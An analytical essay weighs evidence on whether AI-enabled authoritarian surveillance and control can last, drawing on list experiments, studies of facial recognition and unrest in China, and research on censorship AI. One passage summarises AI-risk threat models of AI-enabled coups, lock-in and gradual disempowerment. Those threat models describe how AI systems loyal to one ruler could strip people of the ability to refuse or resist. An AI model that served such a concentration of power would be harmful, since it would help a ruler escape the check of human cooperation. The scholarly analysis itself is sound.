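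Sincere approval may not be secure either. The Russians in Buckley and colleagues' experiments seem to have changed their minds after reading a sentence or two of accurate polling news. A government whose supporters admire it partly because they think everyone else does could lose them quickly if they stopped believing this, even if none of them had ever lied to a pollster. *How popular is Putin really* adds that repression helps prevent such a loss by making people afraid to show their opposition, which keeps others from learning of it.

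## What do these estimates say about whether AI-enabled control will last?

Estimates of private opinion can only help predict whether AI-enabled control will last if that control depends on what people privately think, and scholars also disagree about whether it does. Some expect control to last because most people accept it, while others think much of this acceptance is feigned and could collapse. Several writers on AI risk expect hidden opposition to matter less over time, because software can find organisers early and replace many of the soldiers and officials a ruler now needs. Another argument is that software trained on what frightened people say will mislead the ruler. More than one of these views can be right. For example, most people might accept surveillance while the government misjudges the minority who don't.

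### Control that people accept

A government whose citizens want surveillance needs little force to keep it. The evidence that people in China accept street cameras is fairly strong. A majority still supported the cameras after both of the borrowed corrections for concealment, and most supporters seem to keep supporting them after reading about their political uses.

Habit may strengthen this acceptance. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that constant monitoring makes people follow rules routinely, because they regulate themselves and watch one another. The effect weakens as people get used to surveillance and reconsider the risk of breaking a rule. This makes cameras less useful for enforcing rules, but people who no longer notice the cameras also have less reason to object.

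A lack of visible repression is weaker evidence of acceptance when a government can hide repression. In *Revealed and Concealed Repression*, Titova and colleagues model a government that can either give in to activists or repress them, and can hide the repression from the public. When hiding becomes easier, the government represses more and hides a larger share of it, so visible repression can fall while the total rises. Brazil's military government may be an example. Between 1964 and 1979, it tended to ban a smaller share of the books submitted to its censors in years when it secretly killed more opponents. The correlation was −0.45, but it rests on at most 16 years of data and is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

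Titova and colleagues then estimated total repression in Russia from 2020 to 2025, month by month:

total repression = 1 − P × (q − q′) / (1 − q)

P is the share of days with publicly reported state violence against civilians. q is the public's average approval of the opposition before the month, on a scale from 0 to 1, and q′ is the same average at the end of the month. The index also counts activists who do not organise because they expect punishment. Replacing the first 1 in the formula with q gives a second index, which measures repression of activists whose success the public thinks would benefit the public.

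Total repression stayed close to its maximum of 1 throughout, although visible repression was lower in the early years. The index for activists whom the public favours declined. Titova and colleagues suggest that Russians increasingly saw the state's actions against activists as legitimate.

These results depend heavily on the formula, as an invented example shows. If approval of the opposition falls from 30 to 20 per cent in a month, and reports of state violence appear on half the days, total repression is 1 − 0.5 × 0.10/0.70 = 0.93. Even so large a fall barely moves the index, so it would stay near 1 under almost any realistic poll results. The index for favoured activists is 0.30 − 0.07 = 0.23, which is not far from the approval figure itself. The real approval figures come from VTsIOM, the state-owned pollster. If a third of the opposition's sympathisers became too frightened to admit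 their sympathy, this second index would fall by about a third, wrongly suggesting that the state was repressing fewer of the activists people favour. Titova and colleagues acknowledge the pollster's ties to the government and call their estimates a proof of concept.

Anyone who uses approval figures to justify control can make the same mistake. Chinese officials have answered American criticism by citing satisfaction with the government, and they could defend surveillance by citing the 82 per cent who supported cameras in the 2018 survey. But approving of cameras does not mean approving of the state reading one's e-mail. Surveillance may also have produced part of the figure, since reminding people in Kazakhstan of it made them refuse to answer sensitive questions more often. Consent also means little if people cannot withdraw it, so an old poll cannot justify an entrenched form of control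 indefinitely.

Lasting acceptance would seem more likely if a list experiment on surveillance, run with a placebo list, found little concealment, especially among people who had just read about its political uses. It would seem less likely if the experiment found that informed support was well below half. Another direct poll showing 80 per cent support for cameras would barely change the probability, because people could report that support out of either contentment or fear.

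### Control that only looks accepted

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that AI-enabled control is brittle because much of citizens' obedience depends on their government seeming to see everything. They call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know whether the guard is watching. People who believe the bluff feign loyalty. If they see the system make obvious mistakes, many may lose their fear at about the same time.

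Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's health codes. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. That November, people in several cities demonstrated against COVID restrictions, some holding blank sheets of paper to avoid writing anything forbidden. On 7 December, the government greatly eased the restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "threshold whiplash", in which officials tighten control until its errors cause anger and then abruptly loosen it.

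The protests show that surveillance could not prevent nationwide dissent. They are weaker evidence that many people secretly opposed surveillance, because lockdowns gave people another obvious reason to be angry, though some protesters also made political demands. The government loosened its health policy but not its political control. It detained or pressured some protesters and suppressed discussion of the protests.

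After the protests that began in 2022, Iran's government installed cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but many women kept breaking it. In January 2026, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, millions of people demonstrated across all 31 provinces, in the largest protests since 1979. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Surveillance can therefore fail to prevent mass protest without the government falling, provided that enough armed men obey orders.

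A gap between direct and indirect estimates of support can appear even where there is no suppressed revolt. The Russian list experiments also produced large gaps for Fidel Castro, and Russians were surely not hiding a revolt against him. Even when a gap reflects real concealment, part of it may come from people who are only being polite, or who would not protest unless many others did. Critics of these governments who treat every gap as a suppressed revolt make the opposite mistake to an official who quotes approval ratings as proof of support.

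Another invented example shows that a raw gap is weak evidence of a large hidden opposition. Suppose an analyst thinks a large hidden opposition is as likely as almost none. Suppose also that list experiments find a gap of 15 points or more in 60 per cent of populations with a large hidden opposition and, because of undercounting, in 40 per cent of those with almost none. Such a gap should raise the analyst's probability of a large hidden opposition from 50 per cent to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.40), or 60 per cent. If placebo lists reduced the false alarms from 40 to 5 per cent and left the 60 per cent unchanged, the same gap would raise the probability to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.05), or 92 per cent.

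A government would have most reason to worry if surveys with a placebo list confirmed that many people were hiding their objections, and those people greatly underestimated how many others shared them. A sudden collapse would be less likely if surveys found that people already knew how common the objections were and still did nothing.

### Control that needs few supporters

If the police can find the first protesters before others join them, even a large opposition may never become visible. The best evidence that facial recognition helps them do this comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines records of local unrest since the early 2010s with 28,023 contracts that police and other security bodies awarded to facial-recognition firms.

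They first found that a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below the province, increased the security bodies' purchases of facial recognition by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. The security bodies also bought more high-resolution cameras. Local officials were evidently not relying on public acceptance to keep order.

Because officials buy the technology where there is trouble, a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at what happened when the weather made unrest more likely. Thunder, rain and other conditions help predict where unrest will break out, especially on days when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. Their model, leaving out the adjustments for differences between places and periods, is

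unrest = a × (stock of AI) + b × (favourable weather) + c × (favourable weather × stock of AI)

where the stock of AI is the facial recognition that security bodies have already bought. If the technology helps to contain unrest, c should be negative. They estimated b at 0.92 and c at −0.23. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more facial recognition than average, the effect of favourable weather was therefore 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, or a quarter smaller. With a measure that combined facial recognition and cameras, the effect fell by more than half, from 0.91 to 0.34.

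Cameras alone did not reduce unrest. Neither did facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies outside security, which counts against the idea that well-run places both buy more technology and have less unrest. But the 95 per cent range for facial recognition alone runs from almost no reduction in unrest to a reduction of about half. The police may also have made other changes when they bought the technology. Stricter censorship in the same places could have made unrest harder to detect, although the results were similar for protests, public demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently. Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that China's stability rests mainly on AI. They also did not measure opinion, so they cannot say whether the people who stayed at home were frightened or content.

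A year after a police department bought the technology, it was also hiring significantly fewer people, and a larger share of its recruits had desk jobs. The firms that won contracts in places with recent unrest produced about 49 per cent more software within two years, including commercial products, and became more likely to export. Beraja and colleagues see a possible cycle in which spending on political control improves AI and better AI strengthens political control.

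*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) examines what a government does once it can identify its opponents. A ruler who doesn't know who the radicals are has to keep moderates from joining them, usually with benefits for everybody. A ruler who can find the radicals can arrest them instead, which is cheaper. Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police system that began with population databases, identity tracking and internet surveillance and later added street cameras. Some counties completed each phase before others, so Xu could compare changes in the earlier and later counties.

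Spending on public security rose by about 4 to 12 per cent more in counties with a completed system, depending on the method. In counties that piloted the cameras, the police arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year, which Xu describes as almost a doubling of the county average of 0.13. Spending on welfare and agriculture rose more slowly in counties with the first phase of the system, though spending on education did not differ significantly. Xu's count of prisoners comes from the database of a US congressional commission, which probably misses many cases, but the results held when Xu left out Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing.

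By 2017, the gap in political prisoners between pilot counties and the rest had closed. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide. Both would lead to the same fall in arrests, so we cannot tell from the data which happened. Control would be much more secure if the police had arrested most dissidents. Slower growth in welfare may also reduce sincere support for the government, so surveillance could reduce both consent and the government's need for it.

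*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. It argues that AI systems loyal to a single person could replace them, and that strikes and civil disobedience might then have no effect. The ruler could also use AI to pursue the same goals indefinitely, which writers on AI risk call lock-in. The paper adds that outsiders could still prevent this if the ruler controlled only one state. Its argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers, which were far beyond the technology of April 2025.

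*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a similar loss of influence without a coup. Existing trends and incentives gradually reduce people's influence over important institutions, with no single breakthrough needed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

These arguments do not depend on the public being opposed. They assume that public opinion restrains rulers because rulers need people's cooperation, and that AI could end that need. A population might welcome the change but could not reverse it later. If the argument is right, accurate surveys would gradually lose their predictive value, because people could no longer act effectively on the opinions the surveys measured. Governments still rely on people, though. China's police need officers, and in January 2026 Iran's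 government needed men willing to shoot.

An estimate that 30 per cent of people secretly oppose surveillance should therefore not change anyone's view of whether control can last without consent. Surveys of soldiers, police officers and officials would be more useful, if they could answer safely. If many of them were reluctant to act against protesters, control would be less secure for as long as rulers depended on these groups. Surveys could also ask people how many of their neighbours they would expect to join a protest. In Xu's experiment with Chinese students, digital monitoring lowered such expectations. If people in heavily monitored cities expected as many neighbours to join as people elsewhere did, that would be evidence against the idea that surveillance prevents opponents from coordinating.

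### Control that misinforms the ruler

Fear may also spoil the data used to train AI. People who expect punishment do not write what they think, so censorship software has fewer examples of dissent to learn from. Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes how Yang tested this with 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a model that a Chinese social media company uses to score political sensitivity.

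Yang found that censorship software became less accurate as repression increased, and especially in political crises, when people write more openly. According to Farrell, training the software on more censored posts made almost no difference, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly. A government might therefore trust its software in quiet times and find that it fails when a protest begins.

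In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the activist and former Hong Kong legislator Nathan Law (2026) describes how people make automated censorship harder by using puns, euphemisms and words that sound like forbidden ones. Human reviewers still must decide ambiguous cases, and it is unclear whether AI has made the system cheaper. Law cites a Taiwanese institute's estimate that China spent 1.33 trillion yuan on public security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1.19 trillion. Xu found higher security spending in counties with surveillance, which also suggests that the technology did not save money at first, even if it later reduced police hiring.

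Yang's results suggest that governments might get around the problem by using data from democracies, which *The Authoritarian Data Problem* warns provide valuable information for repressive AI. Law thinks such data are only partly useful, because political slang on Chinese platforms differs from what people write abroad. That may matter less for newer language models, which learn from text from many countries and can often work out an unfamiliar pun from its context.

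Some surveillance does not depend on what people say. A camera can recognise a dissident who praises the party every day. This is one reason Yang can be right about censorship while Beraja and colleagues are right about facial recognition. Xu's argument that surveillance shows rulers who their opponents are can also hold to some extent despite Yang's criticism, because journeys and contacts are harder to fake than opinions, although people can still hide them by leaving their phones at home.

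Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that errors would remain even with better AI, because dissidents are rare. If 100 people in a population of a million are dissidents, software that correctly classifies 99 per cent of both dissidents and everyone else would flag 99 dissidents and about 10,000 innocent people. Only 1 per cent of those flagged would be dissidents. The police would waste much effort and could anger many people who had done nothing.

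However, dissidents would be 100 times as common on that list of about 10,000 people as in the general population, so the list could be very useful to a police force willing to harass innocent people. If the software wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000, about half of the people on the list would be dissidents. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can strengthen control in some settings, such as confirming the identity of a known suspect.

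A government may survive even if it misjudges public opinion. One reader replied to Farrell that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 with the help of local officials' reports and informants, and does not need especially good data on what people think. This is a fair objection to any forecast of collapse, because Yang measured how accurate censorship is, not whether a government survives. But Farrell points out that rulers do want to know what people think, which is why some run opinion polls that only officials may read.

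Surveys would support the idea that AI misleads rulers if they found that private opinion differed widely from what people posted online, especially in the most repressive places. The idea would be less plausible if posts and formal complaints closely followed private opinion. The overall level of support for surveillance would not show whether the idea is right, because a ruler can misjudge a loyal public as well as a hostile one. An accurate list experiment could even help the government by providing some of the information its software lacks, so that officials could change an unpopular policy before anyone protested.
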